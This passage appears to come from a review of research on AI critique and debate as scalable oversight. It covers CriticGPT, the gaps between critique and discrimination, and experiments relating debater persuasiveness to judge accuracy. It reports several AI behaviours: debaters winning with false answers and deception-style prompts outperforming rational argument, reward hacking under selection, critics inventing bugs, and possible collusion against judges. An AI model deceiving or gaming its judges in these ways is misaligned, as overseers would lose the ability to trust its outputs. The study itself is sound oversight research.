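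G, D and C all measure the quality of a summary. The model writes two summaries of the same passage. G is the average quality of one of them. D is the quality of the one the model rates as less likely to contain a flaw. For C, the model writes a critique of each summary, a person decides how serious each critique is, and the summary with the less serious critique is selected. People then rate the selected summaries.

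| Gap | Calculation | What a positive gap means |
|---|---|---|
| Generator–discriminator | D − G | The model can tell which of its answers is worse |
| Generator–critique | C − G | The model's critiques help a person pick the better answer |
| Critique–discriminator | D − C | The model detects flaws that its critiques do not get across |

Suppose the average summary scores 5.0 on a seven-point scale, the model's own choice scores 5.4, and the choice based on critiques scores 5.2. The model's choice is 0.4 points better than the average and the critique-based choice is 0.2 points better, which leaves a gap of 0.2 between the two choices. Choosing by critiques therefore achieves only half the improvement that the model achieves by choosing for itself.

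The gap between critique and discrimination is the most worrying for oversight. If a model can tell that an answer is bad but can't explain why, a person who relies on its critiques will reward the bad answer. The gaps are also a proxy milestone, because Saunders and colleagues hoped they would indicate how good a training signal critiques provide without anyone having to run the training.

The first two gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all. The critique–discriminator gap was positive for summaries and stayed about the same as models became more capable. It was also positive for 3-SAT, a logic problem, but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions. The gap showed no general trend toward closing.

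OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which announced the work, emphasised that greater scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing. Larger models got better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. This is compatible with a constant gap between detecting flaws and criticising them, because larger models also got better at detecting flaws.

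A person discards invalid critiques before they count, so a model can do well on C by guessing at flaws, which may make the critique–discriminator gap look too small. A model can also do well on D without detecting any flaw, for example by recognising the writing style of a careless labeller, and this may make the gap look too large. The quality ratings for summaries also came from people, who had missed many flaws in the assistance experiment.

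None of the three quantities measures how well the judge would do without the critic, which is a more basic omission when predicting whether debate will succeed.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, for a harder task, reviewing Python code written by ChatGPT.

It is difficult to train a critic on ordinary code because the people rating its critiques may not know whether an objection is right, or what the critic has missed. The team got around this by adding bugs on purpose:

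1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug and describes it as a code reviewer would.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor rates several critiques of the altered code, knowing what they should have found.
4. A reward model and reinforcement learning train the critic on these ratings, as they did for GopherCite.

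Critics that trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critiques were good.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT with contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Both models caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to match CriticGPT's detection rate without CriticGPT's special training.

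Inserted bugs may differ from the ones models naturally produce, so the team also used code in which an earlier contractor had caught a real mistake. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of these cases. The comparison was with human critiques according to the paper's abstract, but with ChatGPT's critiques according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one contractor had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem in one of these answers and a contractor reviewed the critique, the contractor substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the contractors who saw critiques reviewed only answers it had flagged.

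CriticGPT's main drawback was that it reported bugs that did not exist, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one. The team could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for each piece of code the critique commented on. A larger bonus produced more complete critiques with more false alarms.

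Contractors who edited CriticGPT's draft critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones, though still more than contractors working without help. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem.

Nobody knew which balance was best for training, and finding out would have required training a separate model with each setting, which was too expensive. McAleese and colleagues therefore assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They noted that this assumption could fail because a critic can remove some human biases from the labels but add a consistent bias of its own, which training may then reinforce.

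### Comparing the critic with the judge

Elasky and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find which measurement predicts whether a critic will help. Their judges could see everything, a setting in which debate had shown little benefit in 2024. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model played both proposer and critic, and the weaker one judged. The critic chose whether to agree with the proposer's answer and explained why, and then both made further speeches. The study compared this setup with open consultancy.

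Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct. The other two worked on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and must apply it to a new grid without any mistakes.

The main score was macro-F1. Let a be the number of correct answers the judge approves, d the number of wrong answers it rejects, and e the number of errors of either kind. Then

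macro-F1 = ½ × [ 2a / (2a + e) + 2d / (2d + e) ]

If 60 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 60%. Its macro-F1 is only 0.375, because its F1 for incorrect answers is zero. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

The table compares the pairs on three possible predictors. "Verifying minus solving" is how much more often the stronger model correctly judged an answer than solved a problem itself. "Critic's lead" is the critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge sees only the proposer's answer. Both can be calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong verdicts. The checking rates show how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

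| Stronger model and judge | Task | Verifying minus solving | Critic's lead | Judge checked: consultancy → debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +16 | +19 | 99% → 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +28 | +18 | 88% → 91% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +18 | +12 | 100% → 100% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +12 | −6 | 82% → 31% | +1.4 |
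| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | +11 | +1 | 67% → 53% | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges and made no significant difference to the other two. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions for the judge, and Elasky and colleagues consider this figure more reliable.

Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. The first three judges wrongly approved 16% to 28% of all the answers they saw under consultancy, and 8% to 19% under debate. They rejected correct answers about as rarely under both.

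Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the three pairs that benefited, removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. For the larger Qwen pair, a single critique cost about 2 cents per programming problem, compared with 6 cents for a full debate. Later speeches might still be useful in training, which this experiment did not include.

### Why verification ability was not enough

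Critique can help a judge only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. A common argument for critique, that checking an answer is easier than finding one, compares two abilities of the stronger model and leaves out the judge. Checking was easier for the stronger model in all five pairs, including the two that gained nothing from debate.

This is clearer in a rerun of the first pair that kept the same answers and speeches and changed only the judge's model or instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and trace through the program independently, while the simpler version omitted this.

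| Judge | Score from the answer alone | Score after debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original instructions | 66.1 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler instructions | 74.6 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original instructions | 80.1 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler instructions | 78.8 | 83.9 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The stronger model's advantage at verifying over solving was the same in every row because the debaters had not changed. But with a better judge, the critic's lead over the judge fell from 19 points to between 5 and 7, and most of the gain from debate disappeared with it. The scores after debate hardly changed, so debate had been making up for the weaker judge's shortcomings.

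### What a judge does with an objection

A critic's lead is useful only if the judge uses it. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, reached when every other node is a child of the root, but the proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. A judge who saw only the program worked through the problem's examples and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum, and the judge confirmed it by testing a tree with three nodes, which must have a sum of at least 5, although the program would accept 3 or 4.

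The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. The proposer's program printed 4 when the input was zero, and the right answer was 1. The critic identified zero as the problem but misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote out a table that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues describe the difference as one between treating the critic's statement as a claim to verify and treating it as testimony to summarise. Both judges that gained nothing checked less themselves once a critic had spoken. The largest drop was for gpt-oss, which did its own checking in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw the answer alone and in 16% when the critic gave only an opening statement.

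Trusting critics blindly would be risky because they make mistakes too. On the programming problems, they objected to a correct answer in 3% to 11% of all cases, depending on the model. In one of these, the critic skipped a step while tracing a correct program, concluded that the program failed, and repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. On the puzzles, critics wrongly objected in less than 2% of cases. A false objection to a puzzle answer has to fit several worked examples to be convincing, but a false account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge who can't run it.

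### How far to trust the rule

Elasky and colleagues found their rule after seeing the results, and they call it a hypothesis. With only five pairs, other rules also fit. The advantage at verifying over solving was larger in the three successes (16 to 28 points) than in the two failures (11 and 12), so a cut-off chosen afterwards could also separate them. The better reason to prefer the critic's lead is the rerun with different judges, in which the gain changed although the debaters stayed the same.

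General capability is another possible explanation. The successful pairs were the most capable ones, and more capable models are likely to be both better critics and more careful judges. The tasks do not help separate these explanations, because only the commercial models attempted the puzzles and only the open models attempted the programming problems. Each pair also came from a single model family. A critic and judge from the same family may miss the same mistakes, and a critic from another family might help more or less.

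The evidence that the judge must check is weaker than the evidence that the critic needs a lead. The critic had no meaningful lead in either failure, so debate could do little to help even a careful judge. No pair combined a much better critic with a judge that failed to check. Claude Opus read the transcripts to produce the checking rates, and no human reviewed its classifications.

The successful judges also appear to have relied heavily on the critic's verdict. Their scores after debate were within three points of the critic's own. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many answers it labels properly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop probably occurs because critics tend to fail on harder questions. But if a judge mostly copies the critic, its score will rise by about the critic's initial lead over it, whether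 or not the judge writes out a verification. This makes the rule a more plausible prediction but less reassuring evidence of oversight, because a judge that copies a critic has no protection against a misleading one.

One reader objected to macro-F1 because it favours judges who approve about as many answers as they reject. Suppose half of all answers are correct and two judges guess at random. The one who approves half the answers scores 50, while the one who approves 90% scores about 40. Since consultancy makes judges approve more answers, debate could appear better even if neither judge had learned anything.

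The objection is right in principle but explains little of the result. The researchers calculated that random judges with the approval rates from the larger Qwen pair would have scored about one point differently in debate and consultancy. The judges' ordinary error rates also fell, by 7 points for that pair and 11 for each of the other two pairs that benefited.

The same reader argued that a critic who is free to agree is closer to an assistant for the judge and is not taking part in an adversarial debate. The researchers accepted this. Their rules allowed both participants to win when the answer was correct and the critic said so. In a zero-sum debate, the critic is rewarded for opposing the proposer even when the answer is right, so the judge learns nothing from the mere fact that it objects and has to distinguish good objections from bad ones. The critic's lead in this experiment may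 therefore be weak evidence about zero-sum debate, and weaker still about a critic that has become better at persuading the judge through training.

Whether debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. In June 2026 the team added three pairs on competition mathematics, and debate beat consultancy for two of them. One was the gpt-oss pair, whose judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the answer, 68.2 after consultancy and 74.6 after debate. Debate beat consultancy there because consultancy made the judge worse, while debate left its score almost unchanged. In the three original successes, debate also beat the answer alone, by 15 to 19 points.

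Despite these doubts, the rule suggests a test that developers can run early. They could use questions with known answers to measure how well the critic and judge each recognise wrong answers, then check whether the judge improves when it reads a critique. Elasky and colleagues recommend a check like this before anyone uses debate to label training data.

Known answers are hard to obtain, and developers will not have them for the tasks that most need oversight. Even ordinary answer keys can be unreliable. In the team's earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges wrongly approved 90% of failing answers after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The team traced this to the tasks rather than the debaters, and an automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task's description said that both the first and last dates counted,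 which gives ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. A good critic could score poorly on tasks like this because the answer key is wrong.

### Weak critics for strong models

A critic may need much less skill if its criticism goes to the model that wrote the answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the stronger model revised it. The critic could suggest, for instance, that the reasoning was incomplete or that a condition was missing, without having to decide whether the answer was right.

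| Test | Strong model's first answer | After a weak critique and revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The weaker model solved only 40% of the mathematics problems by itself. There were just 60 problems, however, so the improvement amounts to two more correct answers.

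The experiment also lacks an important comparison, because the stronger model never revised its answer without a critique. Saunders and colleagues included this comparison in 2022 and found that revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model first selected the best of several critiques. Choosing the best of several revisions made without a critique may have worked better still.

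Some of the 2026 results suggest that a second attempt accounts for much of the benefit. When the strong model had 16 tries at each IFEval task and needed one success, it succeeded on 77.8% of tasks without revision and 90.8% with it. When Jin and colleagues gave it critiques that had previously turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find such critiques, it still succeeded on 88.0%. On the science questions, however, harmful critiques removed the whole benefit (83.3%, against 83.8% without revision and 90.4% with ordinary critiques), so the content of the critique mattered there.

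Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer without a critique as it would have answered with one. Its average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, its average rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

This training used a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so somebody had to know the correct answer. The method therefore shows that a weak critic can produce useful suggestions, but not that a weak supervisor can tell which ones worked.

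Critique can help a model improve its answers or help a judge evaluate them, and these uses need different skills because the model and the judge have different knowledge. A weak critic may be enough to improve a strong model's answers, since the model can ignore poor suggestions and may need only a hint to correct its own mistake. The same critic gives little help to a judge who can't assess an answer and must decide whether to reward it. That judge needs a critic that recognises errors the judge would miss and can show why they are errors.

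## Persuasive debaters and the accuracy of judges

Self-play rewards whichever debater convinces the judge, so training should make debaters more persuasive. Supporters of debate hope that this also makes judges more accurate, because extra skill would help the debater with the true answer more than the opponent. If it helps the debater with the false answer more, training will make verdicts less accurate. Researchers could look for either effect before they could train capable debaters, by comparing judges' accuracy with weaker and stronger debaters.

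### Rating debaters

A debater's win rate depends on its opponents, so researchers borrowed Elo ratings from chess. They run debates between different models, have each model argue both sides, and look for the ratings that best fit the results. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, Khan and colleagues set the first one's chance of winning at

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Only differences between ratings matter, so they fixed one version of Claude 2.1 at zero. The version of GPT-4-Turbo they used in their main tests was rated 141, and a version of GPT-3.5 was rated −60. The formula gives GPT-4-Turbo a 76% chance of beating GPT-3.5 and a 59% chance of beating a better version of Claude 2.1, which was rated 79.

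Developers can calculate these ratings without knowing the right answers, so they could use them on questions that have no answer key. For the same reason, a high rating is not evidence that a debater is honest. Khan and colleagues therefore gave each debater two more ratings, one for when it argued for the correct answer and one for when it argued for the incorrect one.

When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins. Training the model to be more persuasive therefore makes the judge more accurate only if it raises the model's rating with the correct answer more than its rating with the incorrect one. Suppose these ratings are 50 and −50. The gap is 100 points, so the judge should be right 64% of the time. If training adds 100 points to both ratings, the model will beat its old opponents more often, but the judge will still be right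 64% of the time. If training adds 150 points to the first rating and 50 to the second, the gap grows to 200 points and accuracy rises to 76%.

### Anthropic's test of Claude 2

In 2023 a project at Anthropic asked whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for debate research at all. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes a ladder of tests, with the expensive ones last:

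1. Choose a suitable task and decide what to do differently from earlier attempts.
2. Show that existing models can play the roles without further training.
3. Train the debater by reinforcement learning and check that it debates better.
4. Train the debater and the judge in parallel and check that both improve.

The team would go on to training only if the second step met three conditions. The debater had to argue sensibly for wrong answers as well as right ones, without refusing or getting confused. Picking the most convincing of N arguments had to raise its Elo rating steadily as N grew, since this selection imitates what training would do. A judge who read the arguments also had to beat a "blind" judge who saw only the question and two possible answers, even if the blind judge could reason step by step. The team did not expect the judge to match one who had read the whole text, at least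 not without training.

The task was to answer QuALITY reading questions with the story hidden from the judge. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, debaters had failed to engage with their opponents and had not been coherent enough for several rounds. The team therefore dropped replies. Each debater wrote one opening statement without seeing the other's, and tried to answer the most obvious objections in advance. Radhakrishnan thought this kept many of debate's benefits, though he expected to need several rounds eventually. But without replies, the experiment could not show whether a debater can expose a particular lie after hearing it.

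The prompted models did well enough for the team to start training. The debater received a higher reward the more strongly the judge favoured its answer over the other one. The judge learned to predict the correct answers from the arguments, and the blind judge learned from the same questions without any arguments. The team then tested both judges on 500 new questions.

| Training step | Judge who read the arguments | Blind judge |
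|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge did not improve, so the judge who read the arguments had probably learned something about evaluating them and not just how to guess from the wording of a question. The second judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but both figures are averages over all the debaters, weak and strong. The rise therefore reflects a better judge and is not evidence that better debaters help.

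The debaters' Elo ratings rose with training, and rose further when the team also selected the best of several arguments. But when opponents were equally strong, the judge's accuracy had no clear relation to their strength. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough for a relation to appear. Accuracy was much lower when one debater was stronger than the other, although the fully trained judge did better in these debates than the earlier judges.

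Claude 2 models could do the task and training worked, but the project had tried only one task. Radhakrishnan considered the shortage of tasks and data the biggest obstacle to further gains.

### A tournament with hidden stories

Khan and colleagues also hid QuALITY stories from the judge but compared a much wider range of debaters. They built 20 debaters from four language models. Some debaters wrote up to 32 versions of each argument and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Others revised their arguments after reading critiques. Matching every debater with every other would have taken 190 pairings, so the team ran a four-round tournament in which debaters met opponents of similar strength. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 different questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

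Debaters with higher ratings had a larger advantage when they argued for the correct answer, and judges who heard them were more accurate. The trend also appeared with two other models as judges. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for correct answers, so selecting the most persuasive arguments mostly improves the case for incorrect ones. In a debate, an opponent can use the same extra skill to rebut those arguments.

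With the strongest debaters, the model judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 54% in consultancy and 48% without help. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates in which the judge asked no questions, and 60% of the time without help.

The human results only partly support the relation between persuasiveness and accuracy. People were less accurate when they judged weaker debaters, which were versions of Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 (rated −60). However, the results for these two were very similar, even though Claude would be expected to win 69% of debates between them based on their ratings. The ratings came from model judges, and people may find different arguments persuasive.

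A debater's rating can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its case. GPT-4-Turbo favored longer arguments, so debaters gained points by writing 300 words instead of 100. Khan and colleagues limited this effect by filtering out arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

Accuracy can also be misleading because debaters assigned a false answer often conceded, which makes the judge's job easy. If they always conceded, the judge would be right every time, but the method would be useless for questions the debater gets wrong. The team therefore recommends using debaters' ratings, rather than the judge's accuracy, to guide improvements to the debaters.

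*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) found a similar relation on the same kind of task by changing only the debaters' instructions. The experiment started with 35 prompts in seven styles, including rational argument, appeals to authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, an algorithm dropped the half of the prompts in each style that won least often and had a model write variations on the rest. In a run with a small model and ten questions, the correlation between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy was 0.89.

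That figure probably overstates the relation among competent debaters, because one of the seven styles was deliberately inept and the algorithm kept its worst prompts. In a run with 100 questions, prompts based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations. So a judge can become more accurate on average while the most successful debaters are instructed to deceive.

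### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues looked for the same relation in 2024 on tasks with and without a hidden article. They used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four arguments. Each debater gave only an opening argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings. Their rating formula divides the point difference by 500 instead of 400, so a lead of 200 points means a 72% chance of winning, compared with 76% in the earlier study.

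All five debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. On the tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, though the improvement was smaller and less consistent than in the earlier study. On the tasks where the judge could see everything, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied little from one debater to another. The advantage of arguing for the correct answer did not clearly grow with the debater's strength.

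Choosing the best of four arguments raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating as a debater but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues called this "a mildly negative sign" for training, because this method, known as best-of-N, is supposed to imitate training.

Debate also gave judges little help on text tasks where no article was hidden from them. GPT-3.5 judged significantly better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), but Gemini Pro 1.0 did not. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate, possibly because it was too weak to follow one. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse, but it was judging copies of itself, so it didn't need help the way a weaker judge would.

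Khan and colleagues ran into the same problem before they settled on stories hidden from the judge. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse than with simpler prompting on nine of ten benchmarks. GPT-4 debaters did not help Claude 2 answer exam questions either. The team chose the hidden-story task partly because debate had failed on others. That was a reasonable way to find a usable test, but it means their positive result is a poor guide to how often debate works.

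A later replication used grade-school mathematics, where the judge can see the whole problem. The researchers took 100 problems and generated a wrong answer with a worked solution for each. Seven models debated in a single round, and four models judged. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge working alone.

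The ratings in that experiment are hard to interpret as measures of skill. GPT-4o, one of the most capable debaters, came fifth, sixth or last with every judge, including GPT-4o itself, while GPT-3.5 Turbo came first with two of the four judges. Some judges seemed to favour debaters from their own model family. GPT-4o may also have tended to avoid defending wrong answers, which would lower its rating without making it worse at defending right ones. The replication is therefore stronger evidence that ratings can fail to track skill than that skilled debaters cannot help judges.

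### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in more than what the judge could see.

| Experiment | Source text hidden from judge? | How debaters differed | Accuracy with more persuasive debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Yes | One model, with more training or selection | No clear change |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | Four models, with selection or revision | Higher |
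| Kenton and colleagues, hidden article | Yes | Four models, one also with selection | Somewhat higher |
| Kenton and colleagues, other tasks | No | The same debaters | Little difference |
| Mathematics replication | No | Seven models | No positive relation |

Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that judges who cannot see the source depend more on debaters. A better debater finds a more revealing passage, and the judge has no other way to learn what it says. In mathematics, the judge can ignore both debaters and try to solve the problem. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that critics helped most when they were much better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.

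But Anthropic found no clear relation between debaters' persuasiveness and judges' accuracy, even with the story hidden. Its narrower range of debaters may explain this, because Anthropic compared versions of one model, while Khan and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered most for a debater's rating. A wide range isn't always necessary, though, since *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a gain from training a single small model, also with hidden stories. The missing replies probably don't explain Anthropic's result, since Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found their relation using opening arguments alone.

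The judge's own reasoning can also limit its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about artificial logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. In those cases the debater had already found the flaw, though a more skilful one might have explained it better. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, six of the 12 errors they studied involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its case.

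The judge's dependence on the debaters seems to me the best explanation for the difference between tasks, though these experiments can't cleanly separate it from the judge's weakness. A judge strong enough to follow a mathematical argument may also be strong enough to solve the problem alone. The useful cases are those where the judge can check an argument it could not have found, and the 2024 tests probably contained few of them.

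### Persuasion without truth

Debaters may be more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer partly because they believe it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) rated four debaters separately when they argued for and against their own prior position, and found them more persuasive when they argued for it. Khan and colleagues used questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, so debaters who had the story probably knew the right answer in most cases. On a question that a capable model gets wrong, the same tendency would help the side defending the wrong answer.

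Judges also respond to things unrelated to the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which one debater exploited a known bias in human judgment, for example by being wordy. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies in the debaters' stories sided with that debater in only 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 (63%) for the other judges. Noticing a bias did not seem to protect judges, since those whose explanations alluded to one sided with that debater in 8 of 13 cases, about as often as those who mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in the reasoning. The small groups make these comparisons uncertain, but they suggest that warning judges about biases may help less than teaching them to check whether a story is consistent.

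Adding more judges does not necessarily solve the problem. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When the panel members were alike, minorities that started with the correct answer gave it up more often than mistaken minorities accepted it, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In more diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

### Modelling the capability gap

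A developer also needs to know what happens as the capability gap between the debaters and the judge widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch a problem, and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. In debate, the debaters are Houdinis and the judge is the Guard, who wins by picking the right answer.

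Each model gets one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to the model's general ability, which they measure by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assume that skill at the game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and finally levels off when more ability no longer helps:

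game rating = lowest rating + α × (general ability − ability needed to start improving)

This applies to the rising part of the line, where α is the slope. Suppose α is 0.5 for judges and zero for debaters. A judge that gains 200 points of general ability then gains 100 points at the game, which raises its chance of beating an evenly matched opponent from 50% to 64%. Debaters that gain 200 points of general ability get no better at the game.

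Engels and colleagues found roughly this pattern on TruthfulQA. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters neither helped nor hurt the judges. Results were similar on reading questions and logic puzzles, while on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, performance mostly stayed flat as either judges or debaters became more capable. Engels and colleagues consider this promising, because in some of their other games a more capable Houdini was harder to stop. But debate's supporters hoped that stronger debaters would make the judge more accurate, and these results show no sign of that.

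The paper also estimates how well oversight would work in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed. With the best number of stages and a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. Debate's lead means little because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

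The 400-point gap is an extrapolation, because the models in the study ranged only from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a difference of 274 points. The estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that the stages are independent, although one failure could make the next more likely. The debate experiments used only 20 questions from each dataset, so one changed verdict moves a pair's result by five percentage points.

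Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters oppose each other, when advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. They prompted existing models to play the Houdini instead of training them for the role, because many of the models were proprietary. The flat line therefore applies to debaters that are more capable in general but have had no chance to learn a particular judge's weaknesses.

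## Training debaters and what the cheaper tests missed

Debaters can learn a particular judge's weaknesses once that judge's verdicts determine their reward. In three 2026 studies of this risk, a proposer wrote its own answer, a critic attacked it, and a weaker model judged. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by choosing among the outputs of prompted models. Wells and colleagues trained their debaters, as did a team at Google DeepMind.

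### Selecting from a tree of answers and critiques

Arcadia Alignment's main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both proposer and critic, and Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, as the judge. The judge had to say in one word, "yes" or "no", whether an answer was correct. The answer's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes" divided by the total probability it gave to "yes" and "no".

An invented example shows how the selection works. The proposer has written three answers to one question, and the critic has written three critiques of each answer. The numbers are the judge's scores.

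| Answer | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average of the three | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| C (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

If the proposer learns from the judge alone, it moves toward answer B, which is wrong but scores highest before any critique. A critic that picks its critiques at random lowers B's average score to 0.60, so A wins with 0.70. A critic that always picks the most damaging critique lowers B to 0.10 and A to 0.60, so A still wins. Either critic is enough to correct the proposer's choice in this example. The better critic would matter if B's three scores after critique were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. B would then beat A under the random critic, with an average of 0.73, but lose under the critic that picks the most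 damaging critique.

Arcadia Alignment could also calculate results for critics of intermediate strength without collecting more samples. Suppose the critic draws m critiques at random from a pool of M, possibly drawing the same one twice, and keeps the most damaging. Rank the pool from 1 (least damaging) to M (most damaging). The chance of keeping the critique with rank k is

(k/M)^m − ((k − 1)/M)^m

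The first term is the chance that no draw is more damaging than that critique, and the second is the chance that every draw is less damaging. With two draws from three critiques, the critiques' chances of being selected are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, which gives answer B an average score of 0.42. The same formula gives each answer's chance of being selected, using these averages as scores. The result that matters is the probability that the selected answer is correct.

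The group used 28 questions, which were competitive programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean. Choosing answers by the judge's score alone improved accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, it raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, so selection produced reward hacking without any training.

The judge generally selected more accurate answers with a critic than alone. Choosing the best of ten critiques made almost no further difference on any task. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, even though the judge approved more of the proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate also did better than giving the proposer longer to think, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

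The null result for a stronger critic is tentative. Arcadia Alignment acknowledged that sampling noise could hide a small effect, and this noise grows as selection relies on fewer critiques. Better critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, because the critic worked out an input on which the program failed.

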